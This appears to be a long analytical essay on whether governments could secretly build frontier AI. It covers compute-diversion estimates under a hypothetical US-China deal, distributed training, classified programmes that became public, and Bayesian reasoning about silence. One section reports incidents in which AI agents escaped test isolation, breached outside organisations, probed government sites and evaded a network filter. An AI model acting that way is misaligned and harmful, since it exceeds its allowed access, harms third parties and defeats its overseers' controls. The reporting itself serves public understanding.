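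They estimate with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out the plan's checks competently. China would count as successful even if American intelligence strongly suspected a secret programme.

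One per cent of the world's chips will be a great many by the end of the decade. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as in 2026. The scenario's median estimate for the secret programme is 1.5 million, more than Colossus 2 holds and more than half of the total that ChinaTalk estimates China can use today. That median does not account for detection, so it includes programmes that somebody would later find. In the branch where China cheats, its programme has 500,000, or one chip in every 400.

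According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments could find many of the others through sales records. The group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the untraced 1.5 per cent.

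One reader of the scenario objected that a decade sounds too long. Without a deal, the authors expect superintelligence about a year after the deal would have taken effect. Yet the secret Chinese programme seems to need until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until 2044 to build superintelligence. Why would one year's work take thirteen or fourteen years, especially when the deal obliges everyone else to publish their research?

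The paper bases its answer on compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, so a programme with 500,000 would have a two-hundredth of the open world's research capacity. If progress were simply proportional to compute, the programme would need two centuries to match one year of the open world's work. The paper's estimate is much shorter, presumably because the programme could learn from other people's published research. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far published research can make up for a shortage of chips, which is hard to measure.

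In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the authors adds that the secret programme would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because the deal would monitor their use. The author worries less about a hidden programme than about the deal openly breaking down. They put the chance that such a programme would reach expert-beating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal would have collapsed or badly weakened by then at more like 50 per cent. They also say that members of the team had different intuitions about covert programmes, and that they remain very uncertain.

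### What changes without a deal

No deal like Plan A exists. The authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He says that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. No government currently has to declare them, and nobody audits the chips. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is based on having inspectors in the chip factories, so it is not an estimate of what China could hide now.

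The amount could easily be larger. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It ran many random simulations based on evidence from indictments and investigative reporting. The median is about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time, and three times the top of the range for a cheat under Plan A. Most of these chips probably went to companies, and there is no public evidence that any went to a secret state programme. But the American government does not seem to know where they all are. ChinaTalk wants the government to make cloud companies identify their customers, and hopes it secretly has a better estimate of China's compute than the public does.

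Investigators can still find small purchases. C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, traced restricted chips to Chinese institutions, most of which have ties to the government and the defence industry (C4ADS, 2026). The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. C4ADS also identified fifty shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips. A programme needing a thousand times as many would leave many more records, though C4ADS cannot know what share of the trade it has found.

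Without a deal, a small programme is easier to hide but matters less, because nobody else pauses. In Plan A, everyone else pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, which gives a government that cheated years to catch up. Without that pause, a programme that stayed at 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 2.5 per cent of the world's compute in 2026 to 0.25 per cent by 2029, if the scenario is right about growth.

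### Whether capability follows compute

The argument so far depends on the assumption that more chips produce more capable models. The usual counter-example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025 and seemed to rival American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Some people concluded that a secret frontier programme would need only a few hundred clever people and a few thousand chips.

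DeepSeek did report training V3, the model underneath R1, on just 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The run took about 116,000 chip-days, a twenty-fifth of what a run of 10^26 operations needs. But those figures cover only the final run. The engineers had to run experiments first to work out how to do it, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the company's total stock at about 50,000 chips. DeepSeek was also following OpenAI, which had shown some months earlier that a model trained to reason at length could solve much harder problems, so DeepSeek knew the idea worked before it spent anything on it.

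DeepSeek has since behaved as though chips matter. Its chief executive says his problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. American officials believe DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, probably in breach of export controls, and keeps many of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026). They were not sure how the chips had got there. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls chips the most important ingredient in AI development. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on them, so its opinion is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's apparent willingness to break the law.

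A cheaper method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Chinese military already benefits from it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the military published over three years, and finds that it was buying models that Chinese developers had distilled from American ones or trained on American chips. A small programme could get a useful military model this way without doing any frontier training. However, its model would be unlikely to surpass the ones it copied, and the programme could not copy a model it had no access to.

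### A secret algorithm

A small programme might also discover a far more efficient way of training that needs few chips. The human brain suggests that this is possible. By one common estimate, it does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. A child also learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. If engineers could match that efficiency, a programme would need far fewer than 500,000 chips.

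In an exchange under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one critic argues that researchers will probably find such an algorithm, and that limits on giant data centres will then be useless. He wants governments to restrict AI research itself, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant points out that if the two governments supervised the research together, both would learn of the breakthrough, and each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if both feared the technology enough to leave it alone. The critic accepts that this would still be very dangerous, but thinks delaying the discovery is worth it.

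Replies to the critic argue that a sudden leap using far less than frontier compute is unlikely. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that such leaps have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. A participant in the exchange with the critic claims that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. He gives no source for the number, but the idea behind it is plausible, because many improvements help only in large models, and researchers have to train large models to find out which ones do.

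The comparison with GCHQ's cryptographers fails here because they could check their ideas with a pencil, while an AI researcher usually has to train a model to test one. A secret laboratory with few chips would test fewer ideas than its public competitors, so it would have to be luckier or cleverer with those it tried. It could read published research, including new model designs and training methods, but it would have to build its own huge collections of practice problems and specialised software, which companies now rely on and rarely share.

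So a secret algorithmic lead is possible, and nobody outside could rule one out from satellite pictures. But a government planning a programme cannot rely on gaining such a lead, because no budget can guarantee the algorithmic discoveries it would need.

### Training across scattered sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need extremely fast connections and usually share a building. If they could work well in separate buildings, a government could use several modest sites instead of one very large one.

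*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a single company across several of its own large data centres from training by many small contributors who pool their machines over the internet.

Training over the internet is much harder. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged everything at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, sometimes 500, before the sites combine their changes. Combining every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 and lowers the model's quality only slightly.

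Spreading a run across more sites wastes more computing. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of it. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need six times as much computing as a normal one for the same result, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

The start-up Prime Intellect used an open-source version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, over the internet (Clark, 2025). The leading internet training runs, including this one, used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of 2025. Compute for internet training has grown about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, so it would catch up in five or six years if both rates continued. Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up before 2030. It thinks engineers can solve the problem of slow connections but doubts that these projects can gather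 enough chips.

Large companies have come further. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Epoch AI outlines a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. In April 2026 a Google team published a more robust form of DiLoCo in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The older method made every group of chips wait for the slowest, but now a central program combines results from whichever groups are ready, so the rest can carry on if one breaks down. The resulting models did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

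The Google team also simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Splitting the chips into sixteen groups raised the share of time they spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the result for millions is a forecast. Google wanted to cope with breakdowns, but its work also makes it more believable than it was two years ago that a government could spread a frontier run across several medium-sized sites. Each site would be smaller, but the programme as a whole would still need at least as many chips and as much electricity, and probably more technicians.

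A programme scattered across many small sites would be especially hard to hide because technicians would have to visit each one to install and repair the equipment. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments and finds that a secret frontier-scale run of this kind would need tens of thousands of small clusters. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep this secret under the treaty it has proposed and is campaigning for, which would include a chip register, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Without the treaty, the odds of detection would be lower, though the programme would still need all those visits.

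### Old capabilities get cheaper

Time does help a small programme in one way, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason a deal could not last for ever. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only the sort of hardware a university owns, which anybody could hide.

The compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time, but the rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. Suppose a training run of about 10^26 operations needs 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. After three years of halving every eight months, matching its performance in the same time would take about 1,300. At the slow end of the range it would take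 about 4,900, and at the fast end about 200. Methods have changed a good deal since 2023, so the full range is a better guide than the central estimate.

Training runs of that size will also soon be common. According to Epoch AI, the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about thirty such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable models that their developers announce.

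Whether a late and cheap model is useful depends on what the government wants. If it wants to stay ahead of everyone, the falling cost doesn't help, because frontier companies also benefit and increase their compute fivefold each year. If it wants a model that can find flaws in an enemy's software, or write propaganda without refusing, one that is two or three years late can still be useful. By then, though, the enemy might have used newer models to find and repair the same flaws.

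### Secret work in ordinary data centres

The programme could also be hidden inside a well-known data centre that nobody suspects. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days. Colossus 2 could in theory finish it in under three days, or in about seven weeks using a twentieth of its chips. No satellite picture could distinguish the run from the centre's ordinary work. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the computing would cost about $140 million, which is too little to notice in the published totals for the American intelligence budget.

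This would pay for the final training run of a model at about the level of early 2025. The government would also have to pay for experiments, and a model at the current frontier would cost many times more. The company's own staff would be the main witnesses.

Seferis and Fist concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split up or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation. That would be a problem for a foreign government secretly renting chips from an American company, but not for the American government if the company had agreed to help, since the staff who noticed the job would be the ones running it. The secret would then depend on how many staff there were and whether they approved of the programme.

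Commercial cover is less useful against a rival that already watches the company. DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia was privately owned, but American officials still came to believe it was full of banned chips. A secret military project there would have been in a building that foreign intelligence was already studying.

### What unreleased models show

Companies sometimes keep their most capable models from the public, and Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known case. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that the leading companies are also more attractive to thieves because they have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws.

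This shows that a gap between private and public capability already exists, and that a serious rival may be unable to measure it. It is much weaker evidence about hidden state programmes. The public first heard of Mythos in late March 2026, when the magazine *Fortune* reported on draft material that Anthropic had accidentally left exposed. Anthropic then confirmed the model existed and formally announced it in April. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March 2026 and added it to its public chart in May. It found that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least sixteen hours. People who could not use Mythos therefore had a rough idea of its abilities within about two months.

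A government could keep a model secret for longer than a company, which needs customers and investors, but its advantage would shrink as competitors caught up. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about one and a half times the compute. After a year, new public models would be trained with five times as much compute as the secret one. The withheld models are evidence that an agency with early access could be months ahead of the public, but not that it could be decades ahead.

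### Whether using it would reveal it

Critics can also argue that a capability is worthless until somebody uses it, and that using it creates evidence. The British had to solve this problem with Ultra. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally tested the argument when their AI agents reached external systems during training or testing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
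| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Break-in: 16 July. OpenAI's part in it: by late July. Detailed reports: 26 August |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April onwards | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent evades a network filter and queries an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

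The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for the critics, because an operation of that size is hard to miss. The victim reported the break-in within three days of its end, before even OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. By the time Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Kokotajlo on 27 and 28 July, OpenAI's part in it was common knowledge. The full scale came out a month later, when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

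The Anthropic incidents are less encouraging. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the faulty tests went back to April, so the public may have waited more than three months to hear of the earliest break-in. One of the models was internal, and another, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on fifteen systems. The public learned this because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and a government running a secret model would have had strong reasons not to.

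The two later OpenAI cases also became public through the company, which had to explain why it was pausing work on its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes the probing, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the agent that evaded the filter. In three of the four rows, then, the public learned of the incident from the operator. The table leaves out incidents that neither the victim nor the operator noticed or reported, and nobody knows how many there were.

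These were accidents, and a state attacking on purpose would be more careful than 700 agents in a badly isolated test. Its victims might find the break-in without learning that an AI had carried it out, let alone which one. Good commercial tools make the source harder to identify. Lohn notes that in 2025 the company XBow topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. A sudden run of clever attacks could come from a secret government model or from criminals using a commercial one.

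Some uses of AI have little visible effect on the outside world. An agency could run a model on messages it had already intercepted, and the people whose messages it read would notice no difference. A programme that used its AI only to build better AI would be even harder to notice, because its eventual victims would have nothing to report until the research was finished. The AI Futures Project worries about this sort of programme. But with 500,000 chips against 200 million, the researchers would probably have to work in secret for many years, and their government would have to keep paying for a model it could not openly use.

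## What has come out about classified AI, and what silence shows

Nobody has publicly produced evidence that a government has secretly trained a frontier model. But journalists, company staff and lawyers have exposed much other classified AI work, nearly all of it American. The table lists six cases in the order they came out.

| Case | What was secret | How it came out | How long it took | Still unknown |
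|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Google's part in analysing drone video | Google staff, March 2018 | Under a year | How well the current system works in combat |
| Missile-hunting research | Most details, and a pilot project on North Korea | Budget documents and anonymous officials, June 2018 | Start date unknown | Whether the military ever relied on it |
| Sentient | Purpose, design and results | Director's speech, 2016; released papers, 2019 | Up to six years for the name, about eight for the papers | Accuracy and most technical details |
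| Training on classified data | A plan to do it | A defence official, March 2026 | Came out at the planning stage | Whether training has started |
| Chips for spy agencies | A $9 billion request | Current and former officials, May 2026 | Came out before Congress approved the money | Which agencies will get the chips |
| AI companies' contracts | The terms of four deals | Lawsuit, September 2026 | 14 months | Redacted passages, and most of the deals for classified networks |

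### Six disclosures

Google hid its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 and used AI to identify objects in drone video. The Pentagon did not hide the programme itself. ECS Federal, a Virginia company, held the contract, whose terms prevented press releases without both sides' consent, according to emails leaked to The Intercept (2018). A member of Google's government sales team warned colleagues that the news "will eventually get out", partly because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act.

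Google's own staff were quicker. Somebody described the project on an internal mailing list, and about a week later *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) made it public, using anonymous sources. The Intercept later found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, though its executives had played it down as a $9 million contract.

Outsiders did not have a reasonably full picture of what Maven does until 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on demonstration videos, reporting on the war in Iran, and a new book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed people who had previously said very little. Manson also told the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, about a secret programme to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons.

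The research on finding missiles was closer to a real secret. In *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, Stewart (2018) reported for Reuters that the US military was using AI to search satellite images and other data for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear launch. He found traces of the work in the Pentagon's published budget, in jargon he called nearly impenetrable, and more than half a dozen sources explained them. The administration wanted to more than triple spending on one programme, to $83 million. The military was already testing an early prototype for tracking mobile launchers. Stewart told the radio programme Texas Standard that it had had some successes.

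Officials told Stewart that several such programmes existed, but he gave a budget for only one. His reporting offers a rare view of how much a successful investigation can leave out, even when the reporter has good sources.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) built Sentient to direct spy satellites with little human help. If one sensor detects something unusual, the software can point others at it. Research began in 2010. In May 2016, Betty Sapp, then the NRO's director, spoke of a "Sentient" prototype at a public conference, according to Breaking Defense's *UPDATED* (2016). The publication's reporter then asked the NRO for more information and got none.

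In February 2019 the NRO released some of its internal papers with passages blacked out. The NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019) carries a declassification date of January 2067, so the public saw part of it 48 years early. Talking points from September 2016, also released that February (NRO, 2019), list four functions: taking in data, making sense of it, directing the satellites to fill gaps, and presenting the results to people. The papers contain almost nothing about how well any of this works. Sarah Scoles reported in The Verge that the programme had reached its first research milestone in 2013 but that the NRO had redacted what the milestone was. The blogger JL (2019) reposted her article as *The US Military Has Built An Artificial Brain. And It's Already Being Used*.

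Scoles's article led to headlines such as Futurism's *The Military Secretly Built An “Artificial Brain” Called Sentient*. The director had named the system in a speech three years earlier, and the released paper offered intelligence staff online training and presentations on request. A programme can therefore be well known among thousands of cleared people, and mentioned in public by the head of the agency, yet still strike most readers as a revelation.

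The plan to train models on classified data became public at a much earlier stage. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a defence official described it to MIT Technology Review in March 2026. The military already let commercial models read secret documents to answer questions. Under the plan, companies would also train special versions of the models on such documents, inside accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

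A commercial model further trained on secret data is the kind of secret AI a government could hide most easily. The disclosure shows that the Pentagon wanted one, but not whether or when training started. The official who described the plan to a reporter had no obligation to tell the reporter what happened next.

Details of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies became public through a lawsuit. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but said little about their contents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Only one of the contracts The Intercept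 obtained, OpenAI's, covers work on a classified network, and it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

Even that contract's wording is in dispute. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. Anyone who leaked a contract for a hidden programme could expect the same sort of argument, with no court to help settle it.

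People inside the companies may not know much more. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work shortly before the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May 2026. One of their reasons was that the military could use Google's models harmfully without the staff ever finding out.

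Sources and documents exposed all six cases. Satellite pictures exposed none, unsurprisingly, since none was known to involve a large new building. Two of the systems, Maven and Sentient, began as specialised tools for images and sensors, and the recent cases all concern models that companies had already trained. The record is good evidence that American officials talk to reporters about classified AI. As with famous wartime secrets, it doesn't show how many programmes they have kept quiet about, because it includes only those that came out.

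### What the chip request implies

The most informative of these disclosures concerns the spy agencies' shortage of advanced chips. In May 2026, current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy some capacity sooner. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the article as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

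According to the officials, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, and the agencies had not budgeted for suitable buildings. They ran their classified AI mainly on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon could not lend them part of a commercial site because the classified data centres are physically separate and have stricter security. The agencies would therefore have had to wait even if approval had been immediate.

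Meanwhile, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, which can also run on older chips. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat after a dispute over how the military could use its models, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the NSA secretly has a much better model. An agency with such a model would have little reason to get special permission to use a blacklisted company's product. It would also need modern chips to run its own model, and NSA officials were complaining that they had too few.

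This conclusion may be wrong for several reasons. The officials who spoke to reporters may not have been cleared for a better-supplied special access programme, since such programmes are compartmented to limit who knows about them. The complaint also concerned agencies that rely on the classified cloud. The Department of Energy runs its own supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories and could have a project unknown to the NSA's chip buyers. A programme inside a company's ordinary data centre would not use the government's chips.

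These replies are reasonable, but each makes the proposed programme more specific. Someone who began by suspecting "the NSA" must instead suspect a compartment that most of the NSA doesn't know about, a different department, or a company. The shortage is strong evidence against the first suspicion but much weaker evidence against the others.

This evidence also covers only the spring of 2026. $9 billion would pay for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, assuming Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt for commercial sites and the efficiency of Colossus 2. If they were all in one place, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten days. The officials said the agencies wanted the chips to run commercial models, which is believable and would use a lot of capacity. But a government that wanted to start a secret training programme would make the same purchase and could give the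 same explanation. Once the chips arrive, critics can no longer argue that the agencies lack the equipment.

The leak mildly supports the view that large programmes become public. The request equalled about 8 per cent of the two published intelligence budgets for 2026, and the public learned of it before Congress had voted.

### Working out what silence is worth

Believers in a hidden programme say that the lack of evidence proves nothing, because a secret programme would leave none. Sceptics say that we would have heard by now. Both can be right about different programmes. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, silence counts more strongly against a programme the more likely that programme was to leave evidence.

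Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of programme exists. This is like having 1,000 equally likely worlds, 100 of which contain the programme. If searchers have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a programme that exists, they find it in 80 of those 100 worlds and miss it in 20. They also find nothing in the 900 worlds without one. An unsuccessful search therefore leaves 920 possible worlds, 20 of which contain the programme, so the probability falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

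If the detection probability is only 30 per cent, the searchers miss the programme in 70 worlds. The probability that the programme exists is then 70 out of 970, or about 7 per cent, so the search has hardly changed it.

In general, if p is the probability before the search and d is the detection probability:

Probability after finding nothing = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection probability | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
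|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 7% | 41% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

Two people who start from probabilities of 1 and 50 per cent will still disagree after a good search, but by far fewer percentage points, whereas after a poor search they will disagree about as much as before. Many arguments about secret AI follow a poor search, with each side restating its starting point and treating the silence as support.

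The starting probability has to be based on evidence other than the silence, such as the government's motives, money and past behaviour. If someone settles on 10 per cent partly because no newspaper has reported a programme, they have already counted the silence and can't use it to lower the estimate again.

Searches that share sources can't be counted as independent. Ten independent investigations, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding the programme, would together have a 97 per cent chance. But if all ten rely on the same satellite pictures and the same few officials willing to talk, the combined chance may be little better than 30 per cent.

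The same rule applies to positive evidence such as the chip request. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that the NSA has a secret model better than any company's. If it had one, there might be a 20 per cent chance that it would still go to this much trouble to use Mythos, perhaps as cover or because most of its staff did not know about the better model. If it had none, the chance might be 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the news would then fit 20 of the 100 with a secret model and 720 of the 900 without one, so the probability of a secret model falls to just under 3 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the news should noticeably lower the probability unless the NSA would be nearly as likely to go to this trouble with a better model as without one.

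Rumours are much weaker evidence, because people speculate about secret AI whether or not it exists. If rumours had a 90 per cent chance of circulating with a secret programme and an 80 per cent chance without one, hearing them would raise a 10 per cent estimate that a programme exists to only about 11 per cent.

### A gigawatt and a server room

The chance of discovering a secret programme depends mainly on its size and disguise, so silence is stronger evidence against some programmes than others. An undisguised state data centre drawing a gigawatt needs substations, cooling and billions of dollars, and might have a 90 per cent chance of being discovered within a few years. A team that fine-tunes a commercial model on a few hundred chips might have a 10 per cent chance. Both numbers are judgements based on the physical evidence and the leaks.

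If 20 of the 100 worlds with a programme have the gigawatt site and 80 have the small team, then after a search that finds nothing, two gigawatt worlds and 72 small-team worlds remain, along with the 900 that have no programme. The probability of a gigawatt site falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that of a small team from 8 per cent to 7.4 per cent.

Someone who still believes in a secret programme after years of silence should therefore believe in a smaller one. This makes the theory much less interesting, because a small team would have an adapted commercial model, not a superintelligence.

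This reasoning may not apply to a gigawatt site that everyone thinks belongs to a company. Detection would then depend on an employee, auditor or official talking, which may be no more likely than for a much smaller project. So although the silence is strong evidence against a large state-owned site, it is much weaker evidence against a secret government contract to use part of a well-known commercial one.

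Silence becomes stronger evidence as time passes. A programme with a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year has a 67 per cent chance of being discovered within five years. If the initial estimate of the probability that such a programme exists were 10 per cent, silence would lower it to about 8 per cent after one year and about 3.5 per cent after five. Silence is therefore only weak evidence against a project that could have begun recently.

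What the public learns about Chinese programmes also depends on what other governments choose to reveal. If American intelligence has an 80 per cent chance of finding a secret Chinese site, and then a 30 per cent chance of announcing it or letting it leak, the public has only a 24 per cent chance of learning about the site this way. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that such a site existed should, after hearing nothing, lower that estimate to just under 8 per cent. American officials had watched Fordow for several years before their president mentioned it. American silence about Chinese programmes is therefore poor evidence of what American officials know.

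### Claims that nothing could disprove

The forum participant who imagined a superintelligence in the NSA's basement took public ignorance as a sign of good secrecy, which misapplies Bayes' rule. If nothing could ever reveal a programme, the detection probability is zero, and finding nothing is equally likely whether or not the programme exists. Finding nothing therefore leaves the probability that it exists unchanged, as in the first row of the table.

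Silence therefore counts neither for nor against the claim. The believer can no longer learn from the evidence and has to justify the starting probability some other way.

That is difficult because the extra protection requires several things to be true at once. A superintelligence that leaves no trace needs, say, an algorithm that nobody else has found, a staff that never talks, chips that nobody misses, and an owner that never uses it noticeably. If each of these had a 30 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be less than 1 per cent. If a superintelligence were clever enough to hide itself, as a believer may argue, the later conditions might be easier to meet, but not the first, because somebody had to build the system before it could help.

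The argument also supports too many conclusions. Public silence is equally consistent with an undetectable superintelligence belonging to China, a bank or a Swiss university.

Silence can be evidence when it follows regular publication, as it did in the physics journals that Flerov read. A modern equivalent would be an AI company that suddenly stopped releasing models and would not explain why. If observers looked for such a change and found none, that would be some evidence against a secret programme.

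### Forecasts and risk reports

Forecasters face a similar problem. The most capable AI the public knows about is a lower bound on the most capable AI that exists. Somebody may have a better one, but the lower bound doesn't show how much better, and many forecasts leave out this gap altogether.

The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". This is sensible for a website that has to settle its questions, because nobody could settle one about a secret system. But readers often take the answer as a forecast of when such a system will exist. To convert one into the other, let F be the chance of a public announcement by a given date, and s the chance that somebody secretly has such a system by then if nobody has announced one:

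Chance that it exists by that date = F + (1 − F) × s

If F is 30 per cent, the answer is 33.5 per cent when s is 5 per cent and 44 per cent when s is 20 per cent. The correction is small unless one already thinks that hidden systems are quite likely.

Most of s should come from companies. Every new model exists inside a company before its release, and Mythos shows that the delay can be deliberate. If companies are normally three months ahead of what the public knows, and there is a 5 per cent chance that some state is twelve months ahead, the average lead is about three and a half months. The possible state programme adds less than half a month to that average. A forecaster who wants a better estimate of the gap should therefore first ask what companies are testing.

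Published statistics also miss unannounced systems. Epoch AI's projection of very large models excludes them, though its map of data centres includes an estimate of what the map misses. Forecasters could likewise state how much of their probability depends on unannounced systems.

Official reports on AI risk can seldom account for classified systems. The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts that some thirty governments support, summarises published evidence, so a classified model could influence it only after a disclosure. The American intelligence agencies' public *Annual Threat Assessment* covers foreign threats, so it might describe Chinese AI but would not describe the agencies' own programmes. Classified versions may well contain more. The classified benchmarking that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could also give officials a higher minimum estimate of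 AI capabilities than the public has. Outsiders would then be reading risk estimates that those officials had reason to think were out of date.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the main exception, but its estimates of what a cheating China could hide assume an international deal with inspections. No comparably detailed public estimate exists for the world as it is.

An unlikely secret programme could matter more to an estimate of risk than to a forecast of dates. Suppose that all the openly known AI projects together create some chance of a catastrophe, and that a secret one, which nobody outside could test, would add ten times as much (a figure invented for this example). A 5 per cent chance that the secret programme exists would then raise the total expected risk by half, but would barely move the average date at which a given capability arrives. A programme years behind the companies might add very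 little risk, because dozens of public models could already do everything its model could.

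## Whether rival states would find out, and what follows if they cannot

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public, but the Soviet government knew about it. What the public knows is therefore a poor guide to what the American and Chinese governments know about each other's AI work.

### What intelligence services can see

Anyone can buy satellite pictures, read permits and search contract notices. Intelligence services can also recruit people inside a programme, intercept its communications and break into its computers. An intercepted delivery schedule might show which chips are in a building, and a recruited engineer could explain what the model running on them can do.

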